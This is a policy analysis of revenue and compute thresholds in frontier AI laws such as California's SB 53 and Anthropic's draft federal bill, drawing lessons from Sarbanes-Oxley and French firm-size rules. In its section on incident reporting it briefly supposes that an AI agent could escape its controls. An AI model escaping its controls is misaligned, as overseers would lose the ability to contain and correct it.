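Anthropic is the clearest case, because it publishes a safety framework under SB 53, which only large frontier developers must do. Anthropic's and OpenAI's revenues are far above the $500 million threshold. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Anthropic vs OpenAI, the Frontier Scoreboard*, put Anthropic's annualised revenue in November 2026 at $81 billion and OpenAI's at about $70 billion. Google and Meta would exceed the threshold on advertising revenue alone. Elon Musk controls both xAI and SpaceX, so SB 53's affiliate rule very probably adds SpaceX's revenue to xAI's.

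An article in the Chinese business press, *一份秘密草案背后，AI巨头的野心藏不住了* (陈, 2026), names the same five companies as the only ones that meet the tests in Anthropic's June 2026 framework. The Future of Life Institute noted last summer that these five also had fuller frameworks. Neither list shows that SB 53 covers them, because 陈 applied a compute threshold ten times lower than California's and some companies publish frameworks voluntarily.

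| Company | Revenue over $500 million | Model above 10^26 operations | Status under SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Implied by its SB 53 framework | Covered |
| OpenAI | Yes | Very likely, but unpublished | Almost certainly covered |
| Google, Meta | Yes | Likely, but unpublished | Probably covered |
| xAI | Yes, with affiliates | Likely, but unpublished | Probably covered |
| Microsoft, Amazon, NVIDIA | Yes | Unclear | Uncertain |
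| Alibaba | Yes | Unclear | Uncertain |
| DeepSeek | Unclear | Unclear | Uncertain |

Whether SB 53 covers Microsoft, Amazon and NVIDIA depends only on how much compute they have used to train a model. All three have published safety policies, but these don't show that any of them has started a training run above 10^26 operations, and outsiders might not know about such a run. According to Baker Botts' *California's New Regulations for Developers of Frontier AI Models* (2025), the act covers a developer that has only started training a frontier model, so an unannounced model could be enough. The law firm also points out that SB 53 is not limited to companies based in California. A Chinese developer that offers a large enough model there could therefore have duties too.

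SB 53's lighter tier, for frontier developers with less than $500 million in revenue, may cover few companies or none. A company in that tier would need to have paid for a very large training run mostly with investors' money. A well-funded laboratory could do this, but outsiders might not know, because it would not have to publish a framework and would have little reason to announce how much compute it used.

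New York's tests are the same, except that they will initially use 2026 revenue. This makes no difference to the five companies above, but it could matter to a startup whose revenue first passed $500 million this year.

### Forecasts of how many models will cross the lines

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast the number of models above each compute threshold up to the end of 2028. They began with the total amount of computation available for AI and worked down to individual models, in three steps:

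1. They assumed that computation for all AI work would grow about 4.1 times a year. This figure combines an estimate of 3.4, from an analysis of chip supply and spending, with the 6.3 that the historical record suggests. They gave the lower figure three times as much weight, and called that choice subjective.
2. They assigned 40% of the total to training publicly released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. The rest goes to research experiments and to running finished models.
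3. They divided the training share among models of different sizes, following the pattern of 2017 to 2023.

Under the pattern in the third step, the largest models use most of the training compute. In 2023 the largest known model was Google's Gemini Ultra, trained with about 5 × 10^25 operations. Models trained with at least a tenth as much compute accounted for 90% of that year's total, or about 1.2 × 10^26 operations. If they averaged 2 × 10^25 operations each, there would have been about six of them. The forecast uses much the same calculation for later years, when there is far more compute to divide among models.

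| Threshold | Estimated models, April 2025 | Median forecast, end of 2028 | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 operations | About 30 | 165 | 103 to 306 |
| 10^26 operations | 2 | 81 | 45 to 148 |

The range comes partly from uncertainty about what share of each year's training compute the largest model will use. Kumar and Manning allowed anything from 5% to 50%. Their data come from Epoch AI's list of "notable" models, which includes only models that are costly, widely used, highly cited, record-setting or historically important. They think this makes their medians too low, especially for models far behind the frontier. A model trained with 10^25 operations may well be far behind by 2028, so the first row of the table is more likely to be an undercount.

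The second row could be wrong in the other direction. Kaplan disclosed that most of Anthropic's 2026 models stayed below 10^26, and the forecast assumes that leading developers will keep putting most of their training compute into their largest models.

Epoch AI projected about 30 models above 10^26 by 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030, figures that Baker Botts cites without naming Epoch. A constant growth rate between those dates would give 77 to 106 models at the end of 2028, depending on whether "by 2027" means the start or the end of that year. Both figures fall inside Kumar and Manning's interval, but this agreement is weaker evidence than it appears because both forecasts draw on Epoch's data and extend similar trends.

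Actual counts are only a weak check so far. If Epoch's 30 refers to the start of 2027, the number above 10^26 would have had to grow fifteenfold in the roughly 20 months after April 2025. Any count made now would depend on outsiders' unreliable estimates of compute.

Kumar and Manning also tried a moving threshold of the kind Hooker suggested, set at a tenth of the largest training run. The number of models it would cover hardly changes, with a median of 14 to 16 a year through 2028 and a 90% interval of 6 to 35. This would make it much easier for an agency to plan its staffing than a fixed threshold, which covers more new models every year.

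### Many models, few developers

The 81 models in the forecast could come from far fewer than 81 companies. If six existing developers each release three models a year above 10^26 operations from 2026 to 2028, the total will be 54 models, which is within the forecast interval. California's method of counting adds to the total because it treats a fine-tuned version of a frontier model as another frontier model, even if the company that fine-tuned it is not a frontier developer.

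Some of the models will come from developers that do not offer them in the United States, and others from developers with less than $500 million in revenue, which would have only the lighter duties in California. Kumar and Manning warn that their numbers do not translate directly into the number of models a given law would cover.

Their assumption about the largest training run's share of a year's training compute gives a rough idea of how many companies could compete at the very top. If the largest run takes half of that compute, at most two developers can do a run that size, and if it takes 5%, at most twenty can. In 2025 they expected the group to grow, citing newcomers such as xAI, Inflection and Mistral.

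Evidence from 2026 points to a smaller group of covered developers. Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, put the cost of training a frontier model at $3 billion to $5 billion, according to 董 in *顶尖风投a16z：顶尖人才涌向AI基建，基础设施设计将“推倒重来”*. *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world’s compute by 2028* (Patel, 2026) discusses a forecast that those two companies will control most of the world's usable AI computing power within a few years, because they earn more from each chip and can outbid everyone else.

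But a startup can cross a fixed compute threshold without reaching the frontier. At SB 1047's price of $100 million for 10^26 operations, crossing California's threshold costs between a thirtieth and a fiftieth of Casado's figure. So the top of the industry could become more concentrated while many more companies cross the compute threshold, and the financial test would then decide which of them have duties.

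### The leaked draft and the fight over 10^25

On 16 October 2026, Politico reported that Anthropic had been showing members of Congress a confidential draft of a federal AI safety bill (Reuters, *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports*, 2026). David Sacks, a technology investor and former AI adviser to President Trump, attacked the bill in a post the next day. He wrote that some of the ideas could be reasonable for "true frontier companies", but that the bill "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (quoted in part in 24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026).

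Sacks returned to the subject on 30 November, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had again called for federal legislation. He said the proposed threshold of 10^25 operations is about one hundredth of what leading models use, which is roughly 10^27. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* reports that he argued smaller firms and independent developers would face costs that richer laboratories can absorb more easily.

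This objection is strong if compute is the draft's only test, but much weaker if a developer must also be rich, as the best evidence indicates. An Anthropic spokesperson said the bill "represents the proposals outlined in" the company's June framework, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Anthony Cimino, who runs Anthropic's federal affairs team, called the draft a "translation" of the framework's ideas into legislative language, in a statement quoted in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (2026).

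Anthropic's framework covers only developers that meet "both of the following criteria": a compute test and a financial test based on AI revenue or research spending.

Some doubt remains, because a translation can depart from its original, and Cimino said the draft does not include everything Anthropic wants in law. Sacks would be right that the draft covers small developers if it dropped the financial test. If it kept the test, a university spin-off that spends $10 million on a training run of 10^25 operations would have no duties. EconoTimes' account of Sacks's November remarks does not mention the financial test.

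His figure of 100 is calculated correctly, but the premise behind it is uncertain. The Claude models that Kaplan says used fewer than 10^26 operations would exceed Anthropic's proposed threshold by less than a factor of ten.

### Startups that outgrow the exemption

Sacks's post warns that startups will "eventually" be drawn in. Few would meet the framework's tests today, and 陈 agrees that ordinary application companies and most startups that build models fall outside them for now. For the warning to come true, startups would have to grow enough to meet the tests, or the tests would have to be changed to cover smaller companies. There are reasons to expect some of both.

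An AI startup could grow fast enough to exceed the framework's limit for research spending before it had any customers. In a podcast summarised in 华尔街见闻's *知名风投a16z：过去75年的“创新方法论”，AI已经彻底改写* (2026), Casado argued that startups can now raise enough money to compete with the technology giants on equal terms. He said that ten years ago a small company could not have spent $1 billion well, because adding engineers eventually slows a project down, but that a team of 20 can now spend that much effectively, mostly on computing power.

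The thresholds can also change, as California's AB 1 and Anthropic's proposed yearly review show. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Representative Trahan released a revised FRONTIER Act in November, so the federal text is still changing too. A founder deciding in 2026 whether to train a model cannot be sure what the thresholds will be in 2029.

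The leaked draft seems less likely to expand to smaller developers over time. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, criticises it as rigid because it never lets the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators or decide what counts as a safe model. Stronger rules would need another act of Congress. This rigidity should give startups some comfort, at least if it also applies to the coverage thresholds.

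The company behind Cursor, an AI coding tool, is a good test of Sacks's claim. In July he said two American companies, Cursor and Thinking Machines, the startup founded by Mira Murati, had further trained the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.5 on their own data, according to ChinaTechNews' *David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition* (2026). Such work makes a company a frontier developer in California only if its own training exceeds 10^26 operations.

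Anthropic's wording is less clear. It covers those who "develop AI models requiring more than" 10^25 operations, but doesn't specify whether earlier training by another developer counts. Suppose a startup adds 4.5 × 10^24 operations of training to an open-weight model that took 6 × 10^24. The finished model required more than 10^25, but the startup supplied less than half of the total. Congress could resolve this by counting only the developer's own training, as California does.

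The financial test would then decide, and counting only revenue from AI wouldn't help a company like Cursor's stay exempt, because its whole product is AI. Outsiders don't know Cursor's revenue or training compute with certainty. If it earns more than $500 million a year and its training passes 10^25 operations, Anthropic's framework would cover it, and Sacks would have a real example of a startup that the rule drew in.

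The interaction between the tests can be illustrated with a hypothetical company that starts with $100 million in annual AI revenue and a largest training run of 10^24 operations. Its revenue doubles each year, and the size of its largest training run quadruples. Kumar and Manning estimate that models have grown by a factor of about four to five each year over the past decade.

| Year | AI revenue | Largest training run | Anthropic's framework | SB 53 |
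|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 million | 10^24 | Not covered | No duties |
| 1 | $200 million | 4 × 10^24 | Not covered | No duties |
| 2 | $400 million | 1.6 × 10^25 | Not covered | No duties |
| 3 | $800 million | 6.4 × 10^25 | Covered | No duties |
| 4 | $1.6 billion | 2.6 × 10^26 | Covered | Full duties |

The company passes the compute line of 10^25 in year 2 but has no duties under the framework until it passes the revenue line a year later. Lowering the compute line further would not change when it is covered. If its sales stalled at $400 million, it could keep training larger models indefinitely without being covered, provided its research spending stayed at or below $1 billion a year. The tenfold gap between Anthropic's compute line and California's, which Sacks attacks, means this company is covered one year earlier.

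A startup that has trained a frontier model can also become a large developer under SB 53 as soon as a company with more than $500 million in revenue buys it, because the law would then count the buyer's revenue. Such a buyer can presumably afford to comply.

Anthropic has said little about Sacks's prediction specifically. Cimino's statement dealt mainly with other complaints, about how far the draft would displace state law, how hard it would be to block a dangerous model, and how much harm a model would have to threaten. He agreed that the draft could be improved in some areas. The company's position on startups has to be drawn from its earlier documents. The framework says the financial thresholds exist "to capture very large developers", and Anthropic argued when it endorsed SB 53 that startups are less likely to develop powerful models and should not carry unnecessary burdens.

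That answers the charge that the rule would cover small companies now, but not quite the charge that it would cover them as they grow. Anthropic's annualised revenue is about 160 times the $500 million threshold, so a company could be a very distant competitor and still count as "very large". 陈 also argues that established companies can adapt to Anthropic's rules at the lowest cost, while later arrivals face a high cost of entry.

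Even so, the framework's tests would cover far less than "most of Silicon Valley." Most technology companies do not train models at anything near 10^25 operations, and most startups never reach $500 million in revenue. Sacks could argue more plausibly that a modest number of very successful AI companies will cross both thresholds within a few years, some while still building products on other people's models. Legislators who want to leave those companies out could raise the financial threshold. The top tier of the FRONTIER Act as introduced, for example, is set at $5 billion in revenue over three years.

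### Fixed dollars or inflation-adjusted dollars

At 3% inflation, Anthropic's adjusted threshold would be about $672 million after ten years, while California's would still be $500 million. The difference matters far more to some companies than to others. The table shows when a company that now earns $300 million a year would reach each threshold, ignoring California's rule that revenue is measured over the previous calendar year.

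| Annual revenue growth | Reaches a fixed $500 million | Reaches $500 million adjusted for 3% inflation |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | After about 9 months | About 12 days later |
| 10% | After 5.4 years | After 7.8 years |
| 3% | After 17.3 years | Never |

Adjusting the threshold for inflation mainly helps mature companies that grow slowly. It keeps a firm whose sales only rise with prices from being classified as "large", which is fair. For a startup that doubles in size every year, it delays reaching the threshold by less than two weeks.

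A threshold tied to the AI industry would do more for fast-growing companies. If legislators set it at 1% of the largest developer's AI revenue, it would now be about $810 million, based on Anthropic's annualised revenue, and it would rise as the largest developer grew. It would be easier to administer than a compute threshold that moves with the largest training run, because listed companies report their revenue and Anthropic's shares began trading in November. But if the largest developer's revenue fell, the threshold would fall too, and the rules would cover smaller companies whose own business had not changed.

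## Why exempt smaller developers, and how have size exemptions worked elsewhere?

California's SB 53 contains two exemptions. Developers whose models fall below the compute threshold have no duties, and frontier developers with $500 million or less in revenue avoid the heavier duties. Supporters of exemptions like these usually argue that compliance is costly, small developers' models pose less risk, a few companies hold most of the useful information, regulators have limited staff, and new competitors are valuable. Some of these reasons support only one of the two exemptions.

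### Compliance costs and company size

Much of the work of complying with a disclosure rule is the same for any company. Someone has to write the safety framework, watch for incidents and check public statements, and a company with ten times the revenue doesn't need ten times as many people to do it. If full compliance took about five employees at $400,000 each, it would cost about $2 million a year.

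| Annual revenue | $2 million as a share of revenue |
|---|---|
| $10 million | 20% |
| $500 million | 0.4% |
| $10 billion | 0.02% |

If the true cost were $10 million, the smallest company would spend all its revenue on compliance, while a company at California's threshold would spend 2%.

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002 after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. Section 404(a) requires managers of every public company to assess the internal controls that keep its accounts accurate. Section 404(b) adds a yearly check by an outside auditor, but most small companies are exempt. The US Government Accountability Office's *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025) cites a survey in which companies with $1 billion to $10 billion in revenue spent an average of $1 million to $1.3 million on internal compliance. Those with more than $10 billion spent about $1.8 million, so costs rose much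 more slowly than revenue.

Small companies also pay more for audits relative to their revenue. According to RAND's *Do Benefits of Sarbanes-Oxley Justify the Costs?*, median audit fees in 2004 were 1.14% of revenue for the smallest companies that filed internal-control reports and 0.13% for the largest. Part of that gap is unrelated to section 404, because among companies that filed no such report, small ones still paid 0.79% and large ones 0.07%. Filers therefore paid about 0.35 percentage points more than non-filers among small companies and 0.06 points more among large ones. The increase was about six times as large for small companies, though this comparison is rough because the filers and non-filers were different companies.

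Across the US economy, compliance takes up the largest share of the wage bill at mid-sized firms, not the smallest ones. *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States* (Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic, 2023) used data on occupations and their tasks to estimate how much of each firm's wage bill pays for compliance work. The average was between 1.34% and 3.33% for 2002 to 2014. The published version, by Trebbi and Zhang, reports that the share peaks in firms with around 500 employees, where it is 47% higher than in the smallest firms and 18% higher than in the largest.

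The Regulatory Review's *Estimating the Impact of Regulation on Business* lists the researchers' three explanations: fixed costs, rules that vary with company size, and uneven enforcement. Fixed costs can explain why the share falls between medium-sized and large firms. Exemptions could explain why it is lowest in the smallest firms. If so, the exemptions work as intended but leave the heaviest relative burden on companies that have just outgrown them. In frontier AI, those would be developers with slightly more than $500 million in revenue, for which the hypothetical $2 million is a minor expense.

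Comparing compliance costs with revenue can also exaggerate the burden on an AI developer funded by investors. A company in SB 53's lighter tier has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. At the price SB 1047 assumed, 10^26 operations cost $100 million, so $2 million for compliance would add 2% to the cost of training, even if the company had no sales. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, argued similarly that compliance would cost a small fraction of what frontier development does. Cost is therefore a good reason to exempt a startup that trains small models, but a weak reason to exempt a laboratory that can pay for a frontier training run. It is a stronger reason in the EU, which applies its systemic-risk duties from 10^25 operations regardless of company size. A run of that size would cost about $10 million,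 so $2 million for compliance would add 20%.

### Estimating the cost of the AI laws

Even after two decades, researchers struggle to isolate the cost of section 404. GAO explains that companies use the same staff and software for other purposes, and that auditors rarely itemise the fee for checking internal controls. The cost of SB 53 is similarly hard to isolate. Anthropic said that much of its framework under the act evolved from practices it had followed for years, so the law's cost to the company is only that of the work it added, such as legal review and filings to the state.

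Bommasani and colleagues expect the added cost of disclosure to be fairly low, since companies already produce much of the information for their own use. They suggest that government can reduce it further by setting up a good reporting system and not asking for the same information twice. Their reasoning applies best to established laboratories, because a new developer without a safety framework would have to create one, along with the testing and internal procedures it describes.

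Incident reporting costs less because most of the expense comes only when something goes wrong, and an agency can require less paperwork for minor events. Developers still need a way to notice incidents, but careful ones would want that anyway. SB 53 already requires incident reports from every frontier developer, whatever its revenue.

Outside audits, which Illinois will require of large developers from 2028, could cost much more. GAO examined 98 companies that lost their exemption from section 404(b) between 2019 and 2023. Their audit fees rose by a median of $219,000, or 13%, in the year of the change. Fees had risen by a median of $80,000 the year before, as some companies prepared, and rose by another $47,000 the year after. GAO cautions that the sample does not represent all public companies. One biotechnology company told GAO that losing its exemption would double its audit fees to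 $1 million and add $400,000 in internal costs.

Jenny McCallen and three co-authors, writing on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, reported a larger effect. They compared companies on either side of the exemption threshold from 2004 to 2015 and estimated that those subject to section 404(b) paid 50% more in audit fees and had 25% higher overheads. The two studies cover different years and use different methods, but the gap between 13% and 50% is a reason to be wary of any single figure for a much newer law. AI audits may also be expensive at first because there are few qualified evaluators and few agreed tests.

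### Risk, information and regulators' time

Supporters of an exemption also argue that smaller developers' models are less likely to cause a catastrophe. To the extent that training compute still indicates danger, this is a reason to exempt small models, but it gives little support to the revenue test. If two companies each train a model with 2 × 10^26 operations, lower revenue does not make one company's model safer. That company may have fewer customers who could misuse the model, but someone who isn't a customer could still steal the weights.

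Bommasani and colleagues give examples from other fields in which legal thresholds are based on the hazard, the company or both. Under the US Clean Air Act, some permits are required only if a facility could emit 100 or 250 tons of pollutants a year, depending on its type. Children's products may contain no more than 100 parts per million of lead, and small toymakers have to meet the same limit as large ones. However, legislators were willing to spare small employers some paperwork, and workplace safety rules partly exempt those with ten or fewer workers from keeping injury logs. A compute threshold resembles the pollution rule, though it measures the hazard much less directly, and a revenue threshold resembles the injury-log exemption.

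Another argument is that a few companies hold most of the information worth disclosing. Leading developers usually discover new capabilities first and have the most test results to report. The government would learn little about the next dangerous capability from the safety frameworks of a hundred companies that lightly fine-tune other developers' models. Belfield expected frontier regulation to concentrate on five to ten companies, and about five are probably subject to SB 53's full duties now.

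This applies less to incidents, because a small company may be the first to see a customer misuse a model or an agent escape its controls. Bommasani and colleagues propose combining mandatory reports from developers with voluntary ones from users. Exempt developers could use the voluntary channel too. But in other fields many people fail to file even mandatory reports, such as those on adverse reactions to vaccines, so a voluntary channel would probably miss many incidents.

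Regulators also need time to read what they receive. Bommasani and colleagues cite an estimate that the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, will need billions of dollars over ten years to administer and review mandatory reports of cyber incidents. They warn that broad reporting criteria can make the important cases hard to find. If one official could properly review two AI developers a year, an agency would need three officials for five developers and 50 for 100.

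If an agency is short of staff, it makes more sense to review small developers' documents less often than to excuse those developers from publishing anything. The agency could examine a sample each year, and people outside government would read some of the rest, as the Midas Project did with OpenAI's framework.

### The value of new competitors

Guido Appenzeller and Matt Perault of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) think costly rules on AI development would leave fewer companies in the market and fewer choices for consumers. In *To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-based Thresholds* (Appenzeller and Perault, 2025), they argue that a startup would have to divert money from its product to lawyers and accountants, while a large platform could absorb the expense. Their firm invests in startups and would gain from a generous exemption, but the argument does not depend on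 the firm's interest.

Studies of Sarbanes-Oxley give mixed support for exempting smaller companies. *SOX Section 404 and Corporate Innovation* (Gao and Zhang, 2019) found that patents and citations to them fell at companies subject to section 404, relative to companies that could delay compliance, and fell more at companies that were short of money. *Has Section 404 of the Sarbanes–Oxley Act Discouraged Corporate Investment?* found no reduction in investment or other risk-taking among small companies that had to comply, and argues that earlier research had failed to separate the act's effects from those of other events at the time.

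The cost of chips probably keeps more competitors out of frontier AI than the cost of compliance does. A startup that cannot raise $100 million for a training run would gain little from saving $2 million on paperwork. Exemptions matter more to a company that trains smaller models and might one day challenge the leaders, especially if legislators later add audits and security requirements to the basic disclosure duties.

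### a16z's case for revenue thresholds

In May 2025, when California was still considering SB 53, Appenzeller and Perault argued that thresholds based on training cost or compute would cover the startups that legislators want to exempt, because a small team may need to spend heavily to build a competitive model.

Training cost is also hard to assign to one company. If a developer spends $10 million fine-tuning a model that cost someone else $40 million to train, a law would have to specify whether that counts as $10 million or $50 million. The Chinese company DeepSeek, for example, made a model by training Meta's open-weight Llama on the outputs of DeepSeek's own model. The final training run cost less than $1,000 by one estimate, but counting all the related research at both companies would bring the figure closer to $1 billion. The same source estimates that as much as 90% of the cost of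 developing a model comes before the final run.

They criticise compute thresholds mainly because cheaper computing brings more companies over them every year. They cite a 2023 proposal by the campaign group Pause AI to require government approval for any model with more than a billion parameters, a size that most commercial models exceeded two years later. The example shows how quickly a low threshold can become absurd, but it concerns model size, not compute. The threshold of 10^26 operations, by contrast, now misses some of the most capable models.

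Appenzeller and Perault prefer a revenue threshold because a company must succeed in the market before it is covered, and by then it can afford lawyers and auditors. Revenue is also easier to measure. They warn against setting the threshold too low, and criticise a Colorado proposal that set it at $5 million because it would cover many startups. They add that because training is so expensive, even a company with substantial revenue may have less to spend on compliance than its revenue suggests.

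SB 53 addresses part of their criticism, since it applies the heavier duties only to companies above a revenue threshold and does not count Meta's computing against a startup that fine-tunes Llama. But it still uses a compute threshold for the lighter duties and regulates how companies develop models.

Appenzeller and Perault also have a deeper objection. They want laws to govern how people use AI, while a revenue threshold only limits how many companies a development rule reaches. Their view implies, though they don't quite say so, that an exemption cannot fix a badly designed rule. Paperwork that serves no purpose is no more useful when only five companies have to complete it. Such a rule may also burden startups once they outgrow the exemption, or earlier if covered companies pass on their compliance costs. Supporters of SB 53 would reply that some dangers, such as the theft of model weights,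 arise during development, so a law about use would come too late to prevent them.

Revenue thresholds can also be set too high. Appenzeller and Perault mention a Texas proposal with a $100 billion threshold, which they suggest would probably still separate startups from larger companies. In November 2026, that threshold would have exempted Anthropic and OpenAI but covered Google, so revenue alone is a poor indicator of a company's place at the frontier.

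### American companies that stayed small

Any exemption based on size gives companies near the threshold a reason not to grow. Sarbanes-Oxley is a good test of this because its exemption depended only on public float, the market value of the shares not held by insiders such as directors and very large shareholders. Companies with a public float below $75 million could delay complying with section 404.

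*Unintended Consequences of Granting Small Firms Exemptions from Securities Regulation* (Gao, Wu and Zimmerman, 2008) compared exempt companies with somewhat larger ones that had to comply, before and after regulators began postponing the requirement for small companies in 2003. This difference-in-differences method removes any gap between the two groups that existed before the exemption. The main sample had 6,946 observations, each covering one company for one year.

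After the exemption began, exempt companies became 8.5 percentage points more likely to stay below a float of $75 million the following year, relative to the comparison group. They also paid out more cash to shareholders. Exempt companies with a float of at least $45 million, which were closest to losing the exemption, reduced their investment by 3.3% of total assets relative to smaller exempt companies.

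Some of the tactics relied on timing. Regulators measured each company's float once a year, on the last business day of its second fiscal quarter. Exempt companies announced more bad news and reported lower earnings in that quarter, which would have lowered their share price just before the measurement. Gao and colleagues could not establish whether managers were protecting shareholders from a costly rule or themselves from scrutiny. They also did not test whether the exemption benefited society overall.

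Iliev (2010), in *The Effect of SOX Section 404*, measured what companies avoided by keeping their float below $75 million. He compared companies just above that threshold with companies just below it, since they should otherwise have been much alike. Some companies had manipulated their float by 2004, so he predicted which side each would fall on using its float in 2002, before companies had a reason to adjust it. In a sample of 301 companies, he found that section 404 made reported earnings more conservative but imposed real costs, and that compliance reduced the market value of small companies. Gao and colleagues, citing an earlier draft of his paper, report that audit fees doubled in the first year for small companies that complied.

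Later evidence suggests that few companies held down their size for long to stay exempt. Dharmapala (2023), in *Estimating Firms’ Responses to Securities Regulation Using a Bunching Approach*, collected public float figures from company filings for 1993 to 2015 and looked for bunching, an unusual number of figures just below $75 million. He estimated how many there would have been without the rule by fitting a smooth curve to the companies farther from the threshold. From 2003 onwards, he found 151 more observations between $66 million and $75 million than the 1,121 he expected, an excess of about 13%. Nearly all of the excess came before 2010, the year Congress made the exemption permanent.

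Dharmapala concludes that the results cast some doubt on claims that the burden is large, though he acknowledges that companies may also have found it too expensive to hold down their float. Falling compliance costs are unlikely to explain the change, since McCallen and her co-authors found that the extra costs of section 404(b) shrank in 2009 and 2010 but returned to roughly their early levels from 2011.

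*The Debt-Equity Choice When Securities Regulations are Scaled by Equity Values* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2016) reports evidence that small companies could stay below the public float threshold, and so remain exempt, while still investing. They could do this by borrowing instead of selling new shares to outsiders, which would have added to their public float. The effect was modest, and more debt is risky for small companies, which already tend to borrow heavily.

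### French firms with 49 employees

In France, a firm that reaches 50 employees must set up a works council with a budget of at least 0.3% of payroll, create a health and safety committee, share profits with its workers and meet several other requirements. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2012, revised 2016) uses tax records covering all French firms from 1995 to 2007 and focuses on about 200,000 manufacturers.

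The number of firms normally declines smoothly as size increases. In France it rises to a peak at 49 employees and drops sharply at 50. About 12% of firms with 49 employees stayed at that size for two years running, compared with 4% of firms with 47. Garicano and colleagues used the size of the peak, the shortage of firms just above it and the lower number of larger firms to estimate that the rules act like a 2.3% tax on the labour of every firm with 50 or more employees.

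The rules harm the economy partly by keeping well-run firms too small and partly by reducing demand for workers. Because French wages do not fall easily, the lower demand leaves some workers unemployed. Garicano and colleagues estimate the total loss at 3.4% of GDP, or 1.3% if wages could fall freely. Small firms gain because they can hire more cheaply and avoid the rules, while workers and large firms lose.

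But some firms that reported 49 employees may have had more. Askenazy, Breda and Pecheu (2022) found in *Under-Reporting of Firm Size Around Size-Dependent Regulation Thresholds* that a large proportion of employers manipulated the head count in their tax documents, which carried no substantial penalty. A firm that only pretends to be small doesn't produce any less. Askenazy and colleagues therefore think the threshold may have had limited effects on growth, and that the economic loss may be smaller than estimated by studies that assumed honest reporting.

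### What carries over to AI

A threshold tempts a company to stay small only if the profit it would give up is less than the cost it would avoid. For a revenue threshold, a simple estimate of the affected range is:

range of revenue above the threshold = yearly compliance cost ÷ profit margin on extra sales

If crossing the $500 million revenue threshold costs a developer $2 million and its profit margin is 20%, holding back sales to stay exempt makes sense only if its revenue would otherwise be less than $10 million, or 2%, above the threshold. A developer that expected $505 million in revenue might hold back sales, but one that expected $520 million would not. A company that doubles its revenue each year grows through that range in about ten days. In France, by contrast, the shortage of firms extended to about 58 employees, or 18% above the last exempt size.

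A more expensive rule would widen the range. If audits and security requirements raised the cost to $20 million, a developer that expected anything up to $600 million might hold back. The formula also leaves out penalties, bad publicity and the chance that disclosure helps a competitor, which would all give companies more reason to stay exempt.

A frontier developer could stay under a size threshold more easily by shifting when it earns revenue than by growing slowly. SB 53 measures revenue over the previous calendar year, so a developer near $500 million could delay a large contract from December to January and gain another year of lighter duties while losing almost no business.

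Training compute is even easier to adjust than revenue, because a developer can stop a training run just below 10^26 operations without turning away customers. State officials do not routinely check the count, much as French officials rarely penalised companies for misreporting their number of employees in tax documents. Any bunching in frontier AI is therefore more likely to appear in reported training compute than in revenue. It would be hard to detect, because there are perhaps a dozen frontier AI companies, far fewer than the thousands Dharmapala could study.

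The French estimate of national losses does not apply to AI disclosure rules. The French rules affect firms throughout the economy, and most of their cost grows with each extra worker. A disclosure rule for AI affects only a handful of developers and its cost is largely fixed, so a developer that keeps growing past the threshold bears a smaller burden relative to its size.

When a small company publishes inaccurate accounts, the losses fall mainly on its investors and lenders, so the company's size tends to limit the harm. A dangerous AI model, however, could injure people with no connection to its developer. Evidence that an exemption works well in accounting therefore does not show that a similar one would be safe for frontier models.

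In accounting, exempting smaller companies from audits of their internal controls may cost more than it saves. Ge, Koester and McVay (2017), in *Benefits and costs of Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404(b) exemption*, estimated that exempt companies saved $388 million in audit fees from 2007 to 2014, but that misreporting about their internal controls cost $719 million. McCallen and her co-authors, however, found no evidence that audited companies near the size threshold produced more reliable accounts than exempt ones.

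### Lighter duties, phase-ins and simplified compliance

Legislators can reduce the burden on small developers without exempting them from everything. The main ways to do this already exist in other laws or in parts of the AI laws.

| Design | Example | What a small company must do | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full exemption | Models below SB 53's compute threshold | Nothing | Government learns nothing from the company |
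| Lighter duties | Section 404(a) without 404(b); SB 53's lower tier | Some of the same duties | Companies still face a jump at the threshold |
| Phase-in | Newly listed companies under section 404(b) | The full duties after a delay | The company may change greatly before the delay ends |
| Simplified compliance | EU AI Act | The same kind of duties in an easier form | Someone must decide how much is enough |

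Section 404 requires all public companies to assess their own controls and larger ones to have an audit as well. McCallen and colleagues found that companies that only had to assess themselves were more likely to disclose weaknesses in their controls, and that those disclosures predicted later corrections to the accounts just as well. This suggests that a cheap self-assessment can produce much of the useful information, although Ge and colleagues' estimate of misreporting is a reason not to rely on it entirely.

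SB 53's lighter tier requires less of smaller developers than section 404 requires of smaller companies, because they don't have to publish any assessment of a model's dangers. The state could ask them for a short summary of the tests they ran and the results. A developer that had run no tests could say so, which would be useful to know, and the summary would cost far less to produce than a full framework.

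Phase-ins give a growing company time to prepare. Under a 2012 law, a newly listed company with less than $1.235 billion in annual revenue can go without the auditor's check for up to five years. Members of company audit committees told GAO that the extra time helped small companies develop their controls. But from 2014 to 2016, 4% of these newly listed companies had to make material corrections to their accounts each year, compared with 2.5% of other exempt companies. GAO notes that the newly listed companies are generally younger, so the exemption may not be the cause.

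A five-year delay would be far too long in frontier AI. A developer that passed $500 million in annual revenue and doubled it every year would be making $16 billion a year by the time its duties began. The state laws and the FRONTIER Act allow a delay of at most one year.

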